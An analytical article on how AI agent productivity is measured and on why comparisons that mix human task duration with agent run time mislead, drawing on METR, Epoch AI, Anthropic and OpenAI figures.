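### From a transcript to human-equivalent hours

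In February 2026, METR published a trial of this method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had generated in January. GPT-4o first shortened long transcripts by summarising what the agent did in each turn, but kept the code changes intact. GPT-5 then identified which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer with full context would have taken to produce the successful output.

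METR tells the judge to count only the net result of a session. In the invented session below, only the export feature survives.

| What happens in the session | Time by hand | Time counted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent builds an export feature and the user moves on | 3 hours | 3 hours | Successful work |
| The agent introduces a trivial bug and fixes it | 20 min | 0 | An experienced engineer wouldn't have made the mistake |
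| The agent plans another feature, which the user then drops | 1 hour | 0 | Abandoned request |
| The agent redesigns a page and the user rejects the result | 2 hours | 0 | Failed work |
| The agent sets up a subagent | 30 min | 0 | Agent overhead |
| The agent explains the code it has just written | 15 min | 0 | An engineer who wrote the code wouldn't need this |

The six items would take just over seven hours by hand. Only three of those hours count, but the agent's run time and tokens cover the whole session. If the agent ran for 60 minutes and spent 25 of them on the export feature, the conversion ratio is 3 for the whole session and 7.2 for the feature alone.

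The judge has to infer success from what the user writes. Thanks, a new request that builds on the work, or a change of subject without complaint counts as success, while "try again" counts as failure. Sessions where the user just leaves are harder to interpret. METR's instructions give no credit when the agent fails and the user exits, but METR found that the judge still tends to count the work as a success if the user quits without objecting. The judge also sees only one transcript at a time, so it may credit the same work twice when someone gives up and starts again in a new session.

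The judge estimates how long the work would take an engineer who already knows the code, whereas the baseliners in METR's benchmark are new to it. People who know the code can be several times faster, so two human-equivalent hours in a log could correspond to a much longer task on the benchmark. A log's total also combines unrelated requests, so ten hours may consist of forty 15-minute jobs.

### Time savings and active human time

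METR uses the estimates to calculate a time savings factor:

time savings factor = estimated human time without AI / human time spent with AI

The definition comes from *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025), an Anthropic study of 100,000 conversations on its chat service, Claude.ai. Claude estimated that the tasks would take people 1.4 hours on average without AI and that its help reduced this by about 80%, or a factor of 5. For developing a curriculum, it estimated 4.5 hours without AI and 11 minutes with it. Claude estimated both times from the transcript, including how long the user had spent typing, reading and thinking.

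METR calculates the time spent with AI from timestamps instead. It divides the day into 10-minute windows and adds up those in which the person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if the person typed in several sessions.

METR's factor therefore divides by active human time, not agent run time, so it is not the conversion ratio. In these invented cases, ranking the work by the factor gives a different order than ranking it by the ratio.

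| Invented case | Human-equivalent time | Active human time | Agent-minutes | Time savings factor | Conversion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user types at the start and end of one 80-minute run | 4 hours | 20 min | 80 | 12 | 3 |
| The user runs two such sessions side by side | 8 hours | 20 min | 160 | 24 | 3 |
| The user and agent exchange short messages for an hour | 2 hours | 60 min | 12 | 2 | 10 |

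The conversion ratio here uses the summed run time of all agents. Running a second session doubles the time savings factor because it takes no more of the user's time, but neither agent works faster. In the hour of short messages, the agent is much faster than a human, but the user saves less time because the work needs constant attention.

The windows only approximate attention. A five-second message counts as ten minutes, which lowers the factor, while half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing counts as zero, which raises it.

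METR's most extreme transcript has a time savings factor of 196. The user sent two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 knowledge graph tools, and the judge estimated that this would take a person 785 minutes. For individual transcripts, METR divides each time window equally among the sessions in which the user typed, so the factor implies that about four minutes of human time went to this one. The agent's run time does not affect the factor.

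### Concurrency at METR

Point estimates of the time savings factor for the seven employees ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, or from about 1.5 to 13 when METR allowed for variation between days. METR also measured each person's concurrency, the average number of agents working while at least one is active.

| Employee | Main agents | Main agents and subagents | Active hours per day | Time savings factor |
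|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 2.74 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 1.57 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 1.48 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 1.29 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 1.38 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Employees who ran more agents concurrently tended to have higher time savings factors, but the relationship is far from proportional. Employee A ran 2.2 times as many main agents as G and had a time savings factor 5.5 times as high. Each person's factor divided by their number of main agents ranges from 2 to 5. Among D, E and F, the person with the most agents had the lowest factor.

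How people work with their agents probably matters too. Employee A writes detailed plans and instructions for checking the result, which sometimes let an agent run for one to three hours or more while he starts other sessions. He often has more than ten terminal sessions open but averages only 2.32 concurrent main agents, so the number of open sessions is a poor measure of concurrency. One of his techniques is to feed an agent the same prompt file repeatedly until the work is complete. METR warns that this can inflate concurrency, because the agent may keep running after it stops doing useful work.

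METR cannot tell from these data whether concurrency causes the savings. If it does, experiments that allow only one task at a time would miss part of the benefit. METR's 2025 trial with software developers had this design, and METR now thinks the trial may have understated what AI can do for them.

METR calls the time savings factor a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive people become, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise skip. One employee judged that 3.5 of 8 code contributions were work of this kind, and they made up about 47% of the estimated human time. If such work had no value, a factor of 6 would fall to about 3.2. If it had some value, the right figure would be between 3.2 and 6.

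The factor also leaves out the rest of the working day. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't speed up. Without AI, the same day's work would take 20 hours instead of 8, so the overall factor is 2.5.

### How a day can hold more than 24 hours

Epoch AI applied a similar method to code changes, which are public for many projects even though the transcripts behind them are not. It analysed pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for inclusion in a project, from OpenAI's public Codex repository. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to reproduce each merged change without AI, and Epoch AI took the median.

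This approach needs fewer exclusions than METR's, because failed attempts and abandoned requests don't usually reach the merged code. Epoch AI also told the judges to ignore meetings and time spent waiting for reviews or automated tests. It removed six of the 7,524 pull requests because they brought in code from elsewhere or restored code that had been reverted.

The main results cover 41 contributors with permission to change the repository directly. A contributor-day is a calendar day to which Epoch AI assigned some of one person's merged work.

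| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 or more human-equivalent hours | 24 or more human-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Human-equivalent hours measure how long the output would take a person to produce by hand, so one day can contain more than 24 of them. If a contributor uses agents to finish six changes in a day and each would take five hours by hand, the day contains 30 human-equivalent hours, whether the agents ran for two hours or, with several working at once, for 40. In a more extreme case, multiplying the average active time of METR's employee A by his time savings factor gives roughly 130 human-equivalent hours per active day.

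Some of these days may come from the way Epoch AI assigns work to dates. It splits the estimate for a pull request evenly across the days on which the contributor made commits for it, so a 60-hour change with commits on Monday and Tuesday adds 30 hours to each day. If someone writes a 30-hour change without AI over four days and commits it only on the last, all 30 hours fall on that day. Epoch AI has no independent record of working hours to check how often this happens.

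The rise since 2025 is harder to explain in this way, unless contributors also began to commit their work in larger batches. Its size depends on the starting point. The share of days with at least 24 hours has quadrupled since spring 2025, but it has risen more than tenfold since the following quarter. The spring 2025 figure of 2.0% represents only two days, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 5.8%. The real uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals suggest, because they treat every contributor-day as independent, although the same 41 people account for all of them and one pull request can affect several days.

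Epoch AI interprets the hours as an upper bound on the time AI saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently. The judges estimate the time needed to reproduce the exact change, so unnecessarily elaborate code can add hours without adding value. Epoch AI didn't measure how long the contributors or their agents worked, so its results give neither a time savings factor nor a conversion ratio.

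### How accurate the estimates are

METR compared its judge with 34 human estimates. Four employees estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated eight more from the resulting code contributions and issues. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of 2 to 3 of the human ones, with some larger misses. A judge estimate of six hours might correspond to a human estimate of anywhere from two to 18 hours. The estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a tenfold time saving from none, but not a threefold saving from a fivefold one.

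In most of METR's errors, the judge gave a longer time than the human did. METR also asked several employees how much Claude Code had sped up their work on particular days. All their answers were below the factor METR had calculated for them, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. Both checks suggest that the judge's hours are too high, although people may underestimate how long work would take by hand.

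In a harder test, Tamkin and McCrory gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks from JIRA, a program for tracking work, and compared its time estimates with the times developers had logged. The table shows correlations between the logarithms of the estimated and logged times, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Who made the estimates | Information available | Comparison | Correlation |
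|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in METR's study | Shortened transcript and code changes | 34 human estimates | 0.83 |
| Developers, in Tamkin and McCrory's study | Full knowledge of the project | Logged working time | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Tamkin and McCrory's study | Task title and description | Logged working time | 0.46 |
| Three models, in Epoch AI's study | Details of the pull request and a sample of its code | One another | 0.95–0.98 |

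METR points out that its 0.83 is higher than the developers' 0.67, but this doesn't show that its judge estimates better than people do, because the figures come from different tests. The judge's estimates were made after the work was finished and compared with other estimates, while the developers' predictions were compared with times recorded later.

Estimates can also have large errors even when correlations are high. A judge that always gave twice the correct time would have a correlation of 1 with the correct times. Epoch AI's three models rank the pull requests in nearly the same order, yet for the median pull request the highest estimate is 2.5 times the lowest. If the median of the three estimates were consistently twice the true value, a day estimated at 48 hours of human work would really contain 24. The share of days with at least 24 hours of human work would then be lower than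 estimated, although it could still be growing.

Epoch AI tested whether more thinking or information would change its judges' estimates for 20 random pull requests. More thinking changed the typical estimate by about 10%, and access to all of the code made almost no further difference. This is evidence that the estimates are stable, but it doesn't show that they are correct. Epoch AI says METR's validation doesn't directly apply to its estimates, because its judges saw code changes while METR's saw transcripts.

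In the JIRA test, Claude also overestimated the time needed for short tasks and underestimated it for long ones, so its estimates were too close together. Showing it ten examples with their actual times barely helped. The correlation rose to 0.48, but Claude ranked the tasks less accurately. If Epoch AI's judges made the same kind of error, they would underestimate the largest changes, which is the opposite of what METR's checks suggest. To find out which error matters more, someone would have to time people on a sample of these changes.

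### Success rates when users choose the tasks

Researchers can draw a curve similar to METR's from everyday use if they have, for each conversation, an estimate of how long the task would take a human and a judgement of whether it succeeded. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) drew one in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* from one million Claude.ai conversations and one million records from Anthropic's API, all from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated the human times and judged whether each task had succeeded.

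On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks over five hours. A straight line through the results crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell so slowly that the line has to be extended to about 19 hours to reach 50%. METR estimated that the 50% point was about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic describes as the main model in the sample.

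The API curve is much flatter than METR's. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, a model with a 3.5-hour horizon would succeed on about 88% of 30-minute tasks, compared with 60% on the API curve. A flatter curve also makes the point where success crosses 50% very sensitive to how strictly Claude judges success. If the API success rate falls in a straight line from 60% at half an hour to 50% at 3.5 hours, lowering every success rate by five points moves the crossing to two hours.

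Each point on the curve averages the results for types of task in O\*NET, a database of the tasks in different occupations, and the fitted line gives common types no extra weight. This also seems to affect the curve. Across all API records, the average human time was 1.7 hours and the success rate was 49%, but the line would put success well above 50% at that length. Common types of task probably have lower success rates than rare ones of similar length.

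An API record also contains only one request and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. Anthropic explained in March 2026 that Claude Code splits its work into smaller API calls, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks. The estimated human time for an API "task" can therefore cover only one piece of the user's project.

On Claude.ai, the user can correct mistakes along the way. Suppose a task has eight steps, Claude gets each one right 90% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. Claude would succeed 43% of the time alone and 66% of the time if the user fixed half of the mistakes. The benefit grows with the number of steps, which flattens the curve. The 19-hour figure therefore reflects what Claude and a user can do together.

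METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas users choose which tasks to bring to Claude. Appel and colleagues expect this choice to make success rates higher than they would be across all possible tasks, because people avoid requests they think will fail.

A hypothetical set of 400 eight-hour tasks illustrates how large the effect can be. Claude succeeds on 90% of the 100 tasks that suit it and on 10% of the other 300, so a benchmark containing them all would show 30% success. If users can usually tell which tasks suit Claude, and bring it all 100 of those but only 60 of the others, Claude completes 96 of 160 tasks and the log shows 60% success.

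Suppose a better model succeeds on 30% of the difficult tasks and still on 90% of the suitable ones. The benchmark result rises to 45%. If the improvement leads users to bring all 400 tasks, the success rate in the log is also 45%, down from 60% even though the model is better. Appel and colleagues warn that better models may not raise their curve, since people may respond by asking for harder things.

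Success also depends on who the users are. In its March 2026 edition, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Among people doing the same narrow type of task, the gap was about 3 points. The longer-standing users may have learned to use Claude better, or people who got poor results may have stopped using it. Either way, an influx of new users could lower the curve even if the model stayed the same. For coding agents, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that Claude does more work per instruction when the user knows more about the subject.

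The main chapters of the March and June 2026 editions do not update the success curve. A new version would have to account for a change in how people use Claude. Anthropic wrote in June that chat transcripts no longer fully capture this use, because more sessions are long agent runs. In Anthropic's chat and Cowork products, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of messages, but the median Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt. A single curve covering all these products would mix work that a person guided closely with work that Claude did mostly alone.

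### Human hours and agent hours inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports both human hours and agent hours for the company's research organisation. It groups tasks by difficulty, using "the estimated time a human would take" as a proxy. Its 4–8 hour tasks are therefore those estimated to take a person four to eight hours, and the agent may have run for much less or much more time.

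Over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI's success rates thus include help from researchers, as the Claude.ai rates include help from users. OpenAI's rates do not give a time horizon in METR's sense, and they leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 50 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported rate is 71%, although the true rate could be from 50% to 80%.

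According to the same post, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of run time for every workday of human labour in mid-August. With eight-hour workdays, that is 24.8 hours of agent run time for every eight hours of human work. Those 24.8 hours would contain about 149 human-equivalent hours at a conversion ratio of 6, but about 12 at a ratio of 0.5, so the figure does not mean that the agents produced what 3.1 additional researchers would have. OpenAI doesn't publish a ratio for this work, and one can't be calculated from its human-time categories for individual tasks.

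The 3.1 figure doesn't measure concurrency either, because agents can work while people sleep. One agent running for 24 hours would account for almost all of the 24.8 hours. OpenAI tracks concurrency separately by counting researchers who run four or more agents at once, and says this number is growing. Its count uses each person's daily peak and includes subagents, while METR reports averages. Someone who runs five agents for ten minutes and one for the rest of an eight-hour day has a peak of 5 but an average of 1.08.

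Anthropic reported that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). This is about twice OpenAI's ratio, but it covers a whole company instead of a research organisation, and the two companies may count agent hours differently. The ratio also doesn't measure how long the work would have taken people.

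According to Wilmers and colleagues, human attention now limits what the agents can deliver. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees who skip some of that reading can start more work in the same time, which would raise a time savings factor like METR's even if the skipping made them miss mistakes.

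## How mixed units distort claims about the gap between capability and use

In February 2026, Anthropic compared METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon with its own data from Claude Code. The estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, and only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The first figure is 6.9 times the second, so people might seem to use only about a seventh of what the model can do.

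Both figures are dated. According to tdko, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, METR first estimated 14.5 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, and later corrected this to 12. METR's newest results, from November, are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the original ones. The older figures are still worth examining because Anthropic published them together and readers drew conclusions from them.

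### Converting human hours into agent minutes

The figure of 6.9 comes from dividing a human's time by an agent's. A like-for-like comparison would use the time Opus 4.5 would take on a task that takes a person 4 hours 49 minutes, which depends on the conversion ratio.

| Assumed conversion ratio | Agent's run time on the task | Run time ÷ 42 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the raw comparison) | 289 min | 6.9 |
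| 3 | 96 min | 2.3 |
| 6.9 | 42 min | 1.0 |
| 10 | 29 min | 0.7 |

The raw comparison assumes that the agent works at exactly human speed. If the agent is three times as fast, the gap shrinks to a factor of 2.3, and if it is 6.9 times as fast, there is no gap. If it is ten times as fast, it would finish a task at the model's horizon in 29 minutes, which is less than the length of the longest turns in Claude Code.

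All the ratios from 3 to 10 are plausible, since METR's agents are typically several times faster than people. But METR doesn't publish the agents' run times, so it's unclear which row applies to Opus 4.5.

The horizon is also uncertain. METR (2026) notes that its error bars have historically been about a factor of 2 in each direction and were worse for Opus 4.5. Dividing both ends of the published interval (1 hour 49 minutes and 20 hours 25 minutes) by 42 minutes gives raw ratios from 2.6 to 29, so the conversion ratio that would eliminate the gap could be anywhere in that range.

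A Claude Code turn may also cover only part of a task, whereas METR's agents work on a task from start to finish. Suppose the ratio is 3 and the agent needs 96 minutes. If it stops twice, at equal intervals, to ask the user a question, the log shows three turns of 32 minutes. Each is shorter than 42 minutes, even though the user delegated the whole task and the agent completed it. Two questions are therefore enough to account for the remaining 2.3-fold gap.

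### A success rate against a percentile

METR's 50% and Anthropic's 99.9th percentile have little in common, though they look similar. The 50% is a probability of success on a fixed set of test tasks. The 99.9th percentile is a position in a ranking of real turns by length, including those that failed.

Latent Space's newsletter article *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* correctly explains that METR counts human-equivalent hours, but it mistakenly calls METR's threshold a "50th percentile success rate". A percentile would rank METR's runs or tasks against one another, which the time horizon doesn't do.

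Other values for both thresholds would also be reasonable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes. This is shorter than the 42-minute turns, so requiring 80% success reverses the raw comparison, even without converting between human task time and agent run time. The next table divides each horizon by the median turn length and by the 99.9th percentile.

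| Claude Code figure | 80% horizon (27 min) | 50% horizon (4 h 49 min) |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn (45 s) | 36 | 385 |
| 99.9th percentile (42 min) | 0.64 | 6.9 |

For the same model and product, the "gap" can range from 385 to less than 1. All four numbers are still human time divided by agent time, so if an hour of agent run time matched three hours of human work, each would fall to a third of its value.

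METR's curve also shows the success rate at which the raw figures would match. Horizons of 27 and 289 minutes imply a slope β of about 0.58, so the curve predicts roughly 76% success on tasks that take people 42 minutes, which is Claude Code's 99.9th percentile run time. The horizon is longer than 42 minutes at lower success rates and shorter at higher ones. Users who let an agent work alone may well want more than 76%, particularly if mistakes are hard to spot.

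Ratios of human time are also a poor measure of a gap's size, because equal ratios don't mean equal steps in difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian found. A 6.9-fold gap can reflect a large difference in difficulty or almost none, depending on where it falls on the scale of human time.

The percentile has a different weakness. It depends on what people need as much as on what they permit. Suppose a user trusts an agent completely and sends it 10,000 requests, of which five take a full day each and the rest take less than 10 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is the length that only ten requests exceed, so it is below 10 minutes. It is this low only because the user has few long jobs.

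The two measures must also cover the same kind of work. METR's tasks and Claude Code's turns both consist mostly of software work, so this pair is better matched than many others. In visual computer use, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than in software. If the same ratio applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon for visual computer use would be about 3 to 7 minutes. That is shorter than the 42-minute turns, so comparing the two would not suggest that people are holding the model back.

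### What Anthropic inferred

Anthropic was more careful with the comparison than some of its readers. It warned that the two metrics are not directly comparable because their settings differ as well as their units. METR tests a model in an idealised setting with no human interaction and no real consequences, while Claude Code pauses for feedback and users interrupt it. In a footnote, Anthropic adds that it does not try to reason across the metrics. It included the comparison for readers who knew METR's result and might wonder why Anthropic's numbers were so much lower.

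Yet the next paragraph concludes that the two measurements together suggest that the latitude people give models "lags behind what they can handle". It is hard to see how they could support this conclusion if one can't be inferred from the other. Anthropic may have been comparing the test conditions rather than the durations, since METR's agents finish tasks alone while Claude Code's users often step in. But that difference shows only that people intervene, and some of those interventions may have been necessary.

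Anthropic makes the same claim before mentioning METR. It describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and bases this on two findings from its own data. Neither finding uses METR's figure, so dropping the comparison would not affect them, however strong or weak they are as evidence.

The longest turns grew steadily longer, without jumping when new models were released. Anthropic concludes from this that existing models were capable of more autonomy than people had been giving them.

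This argument works only if the model successfully completes its work. If the same model does so in a 25-minute run one month and a 45-minute run in another, it could have managed the longer run all along. Anthropic doesn't report success rates for the longest turns, so the extra minutes could come from harder tasks, slower tests or repeated failures.

The smoothness is also weaker evidence than it looks, because users may need time to discover what a new model can do, and Anthropic's seven-day rolling average spreads any sudden change over a week. The decline after mid-January is perhaps better evidence that run time can change independently of capability, since the models presumably didn't get worse. Latent Space, however, reads the same chart as showing a rebound with the release of Opus 4.6, which would be the kind of response to a new model that Anthropic didn't find earlier. But Anthropic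 published its study in mid-February, so any rebound rests on very little data.

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's employees succeeded more often with Claude Code on their hardest tasks while intervening less. This is good evidence that greater independence went together with better results, but it doesn't show that independence lagged behind capability.

Suppose an agent can complete two out of ten hard tasks in August and four out of ten in December, and its users intervene only when it needs help. Its success rate doubles and interventions fall, even though users gave it exactly as much freedom as it could handle in both months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in the middle of the period, so a better model could explain much of the change. To establish that use lags behind capability, Anthropic would have to show that the agent could have succeeded without help in cases where users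 intervened, for instance by letting copies of interrupted runs continue.

In the study, 11% of the stops Claude initiated were to get approval or confirmation, and 12% were to ask for missing credentials or access. In these cases, the agent may have been able to continue but lacked permission. By contrast, 32% of human interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that the agent needed help. Users' caution limits some turns and the agent's knowledge limits others, but the published shares don't show which matters more for long tasks.

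An overhang is therefore plausible, especially since users allowed more automatic approval as they gained experience. Its size is unknown, and the ratio of 6.9 doesn't help estimate it.

### How the comparison reached readers

Commentary on the study did not always heed these caveats. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), published the same day as the study, calls the deployment overhang "the real headline". It explains that METR's figure refers to human time, but then contrasts "5 hours vs 42 minutes" as if the difference measured the autonomy that users withhold. Its subtitle tells readers that their agent can handle far more than they let it.

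Latent Space's treatment is much better because it quotes Anthropic's explanation of the units at length, but it still describes Anthropic's chart as "a somewhat different but directionally similar story" to METR's. Both lines rose, but either could rise without the other.

METR's graph had caused confusion before. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) recalls that an MIT Technology Review article called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". According to The Star, some people read the graph as a sign that machines will soon do most of what a skilled human can do, others read it as a sign of catastrophe, and company heads have changed their strategies because they believe AI might replace whole departments. The graph does not measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical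 staff, who told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph".

MIT Technology Review returned to the subject in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, it explained that people often misread the original plot because its measures are complex. Newsroom America's summary then says the length of tasks models "could successfully complete" doubled every four months, but it omits the success rate, so a reader could easily assume that models complete tasks of that length reliably.

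### When a long run passes for a long horizon

The opposite mistake is to treat a long run as proof that an agent can do tasks that take people a long time. For example, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* says that Anthropic observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". The announcement doesn't describe those tasks or say how many attempts Anthropic made, how often they succeeded or how long the tasks would have taken a person.

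The press presented this observation as a general ability. Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025) called the 30 hours a big step up from Claude Opus 4's seven. Fortune (2025) reported that the model ran for 30 hours with minimal oversight while building an entire software application.

METR added Sonnet 4.5 to its tracker on 30 September 2025, the day after the model's release. tdko gives METR's estimate of the model's 50% horizon as 1 hour 53 minutes and links to METR's post. Anthropic's Economic Index report also cites a METR estimate of about two hours. The longest reported run therefore lasted about 16 times the estimated horizon.

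| Model | Reported run time | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 hours | 80 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 hours | 113 min |
| Increase | 4.3× | 1.4× |

Both columns can be correct, because an application consists of many features, and an agent that can build each feature in turn might work for days without facing a task that would take a human more than two hours. It could also spend much of that time on failed attempts and repairs. Anthropic also changed the product, releasing a memory tool and a context editing feature with the new model to let agents run longer.

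Even a single coherent task of this length wouldn't contradict METR's estimate, because the horizon is based on how often an agent succeeds and the announcement reports only one run. If the agent worked at half a person's speed, the 30 hours of run time correspond to 15 human hours, and METR's curve with a slope of 1 predicts 11% success. If it worked six times as fast as a person, the run corresponds to 180 human hours and the curve predicts about 1%. These percentages are only illustrative, since few of METR's tasks last 15 hours and none lasts 180. Still, a company that tries often enough can expect an occasional success well beyond the horizon.

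One commenter in tdko's thread points out that Anthropic never claimed 30 hours of human-equivalent work, and adds that anyone can make a model "work continuously" for 30 hours by limiting how many tokens it generates per hour. For example, slowing a 20-minute run by a factor of 90 makes it last 30 hours, with the same tool calls and result.

The commenter then calls Anthropic's claim dubious because the model's horizon was under two hours. This again confuses human task duration with agent run time. A short horizon isn't evidence against a long run, and staying on course for 30 hours is an achievement for an agent if it keeps making progress. But the announcement doesn't support the conclusion that Sonnet 4.5 could reliably do 30 hours of a person's work. Its abilities were far more limited in the physical world, where METR put its horizon for making coffee at about 2 minutes.

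### What happens to growth rates

Mixed units distort trends as well as single comparisons. Run time equals human task duration divided by the conversion ratio, so over any period

growth in run time = growth in human task duration / growth in conversion ratio

with each kind of growth written as a factor. If people delegate tasks that are twice as long to agents that have become twice as fast, run time doesn't change. The invented figures below start with a one-hour task and double its length every four months.

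| Month | Human task duration | Run time if the ratio stays at 3 | Run time if the ratio doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 20 min | 20 min |
| 4 | 2 hours | 40 min | 20 min |
| 8 | 4 hours | 80 min | 20 min |
| 12 | 8 hours | 160 min | 20 min |

In the last column, a deployment log would show no growth during a year in which the delegated tasks became eight times as long. The stable median turn of about 45 seconds in Claude Code is consistent with such a change, but also with people asking for the same small things and the agent working at the same speed.

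Growth in logged run times is just as ambiguous. The 99.9th percentile in Claude Code grew from 25 to 45 minutes in about three months, which corresponds to doubling every three and a half months. That is close to the four months that Newsroom America gives for METR's plot, but the two trends would agree only if the ratio of human task duration to agent run time had stayed almost constant, which nobody has shown. If the agents also became 1.5 times as fast on such tasks, the human duration of the tasks grew by a factor of 2.7, not 1.8. If longer waits for tests lowered the ratio by a third, human duration grew by a factor of only 1.2.

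Human task duration and agent run time can move in opposite directions. In early 2026, Claude Code's longest turns became somewhat shorter while its number of users was doubling. Over roughly the same time, METR's highest published time-horizon estimate for a Claude model, which is measured in human task duration, rose from 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6. Both figures are from before the March correction.

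OpenAI's research organisation provides a more recent example. In November 2026, OpenAI followed up its September post with new figures, which the Russian technology site iXBT summarises in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Between March and October, the share of tasks agents completed on their own doubled from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agent run time per researcher has grown 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day.

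Much of the 11-fold growth in run time at OpenAI may come from researchers running more agents, so it doesn't show that the agents became 11 times as autonomous. By mid-October, over two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. The 5.7 workdays come to 45.6 hours. Four agents could supply that by running for 11.4 hours each, and 16 could by running for less than three, without any single task having become longer. The median researcher's costs grew at a different rate, from about $1,500 to $2,400 a day between September and October.

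### A gap measured in human hours on both sides

Other sources of error remain even when the units match. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two sets of human task durations, both at 80% success. The first set comes from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The second consists of estimates of METR's horizon for the same models, extrapolated from their scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The estimated METR horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

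The benchmark figures are the weaker side of the comparison because nobody measured those horizons directly. Naam also calculates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Using the best model instead of matched models makes the gap about four times as large. METR considers even 50% horizons unreliable above 16 hours.

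Those ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's published success rates give a similar figure of about 16 minutes, based on a METR-style curve through 46% at 2.8 hours and 35% at 5.7 hours (each duration is the geometric midpoint of a group of tasks). The same curve has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes, eight times as long. Success in real work apparently falls slowly with task length, so requiring 80% success makes the internal horizon look very short. However, the curve is based on only two points, and 16 minutes is far outside their range.

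Both internal horizons also lie between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely changes. If 12-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for a model, dividing by 12 instead of 30 arbitrarily makes the gap 2.5 times as large.

Naam and Anthropic both find that models do less in practice than benchmarks suggest, but their explanations are incompatible. Anthropic thinks people don't let models do all they can, while Naam thinks models can do much less in real work because it is messier than a benchmark. METR has evidence for Naam's explanation. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

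OpenAI's results also suggest that ability varies a lot by type of task. Its agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. A 25% success rate gives people a good reason to supervise closely, and a short turn on such a task would then reflect the agent's limits rather than unused capability. The company warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved.
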